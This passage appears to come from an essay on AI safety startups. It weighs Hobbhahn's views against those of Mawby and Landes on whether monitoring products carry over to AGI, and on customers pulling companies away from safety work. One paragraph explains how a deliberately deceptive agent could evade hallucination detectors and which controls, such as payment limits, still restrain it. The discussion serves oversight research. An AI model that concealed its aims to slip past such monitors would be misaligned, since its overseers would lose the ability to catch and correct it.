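Hobbhahn expects AI that can automate research to be a larger version of today's models, with much more training on long tasks, and calls this premise "very load-bearing". If so, tools for running evaluations will need only modest changes, and a monitoring system built for one kind of failure can be adapted to detect others. Even if models' written reasoning becomes unreadable, they will probably still interact with other software through code and English for some time. Hobbhahn says that anyone who thinks safety depends mainly on new theory should reject the argument.

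The case is stronger for controls that don't depend on interpreting the agent's text, such as a payment limit or a delay before deletion. These can also restrain a more capable agent if it has no way around them. Hobbhahn gives the similar example of access controls, which can protect a company from a misaligned model as well as from dishonest staff. Hallucination detectors are less likely to work against a misaligned agent. An agent that was deliberately hiding something could avoid contradicting its documents, and a detector trained on unintentional errors would have no examples of such behaviour. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, which the UK AI Security Institute published in December 2026, gives further reason not to assume that today's monitors will keep working.

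Hobbhahn considers safety monitoring the most obvious candidate for a product that is both profitable and useful for AGI, but says nobody has yet verified this in practice. If too little of the work carries over to AGI, building a product distracts from research that would have helped more.

Customers can also change what a company works on, which Hobbhahn calls "getting pulled sideways". A company might start with safety evaluations for AI developers, then find that the developers will pay more for capability tests or environments for training models. Another might find that its safety monitors sell better as performance analysis tools. A third might find too few customers among AI developers and turn to ordinary businesses, with no clear argument that the work will help with more capable systems.

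That third example is close to what Mawby and Landes recommend from the start. They want to make today's enterprise deployments safer, so they would count a sale to the insurer as a success in itself. Hobbhahn would count it as one only if Apollo learned something from it that will help with AGI.

Mawby and Landes are also less worried about drift. They accept that many startups will move from safety into capabilities work or neighbouring markets, but argue that changing mission is often good if the original mission was a mistake. This argument is more persuasive when a founder discovers that nobody needs the product than when the product works but something else pays better. One reader of the BlueDot article advised founders to present their products as security, because companies already want to buy security. CrowdStrike's purchases suggest that this is good business advice, but a company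 that follows it may end up working mostly on stopping attackers and very little on preventing honest mistakes.

Apollo has become a public benefit corporation, meaning its charter names a public purpose alongside profit. This gives its directors more freedom to put safety first, but customers can still choose to pay for something else. Another reader of Hobbhahn's post thought that founders shouldn't worry much about this at first. They could build whatever sells, grow, and return to safety later with more money and a larger team. Hobbhahn had already listed a version of that plan in the post, selling capability work to fund more safety work, as an example of the motivated reasoning that founders should watch for in themselves. Hobbhahn writes that this reasoning may sometimes be true, but that it is very hard to tell when.
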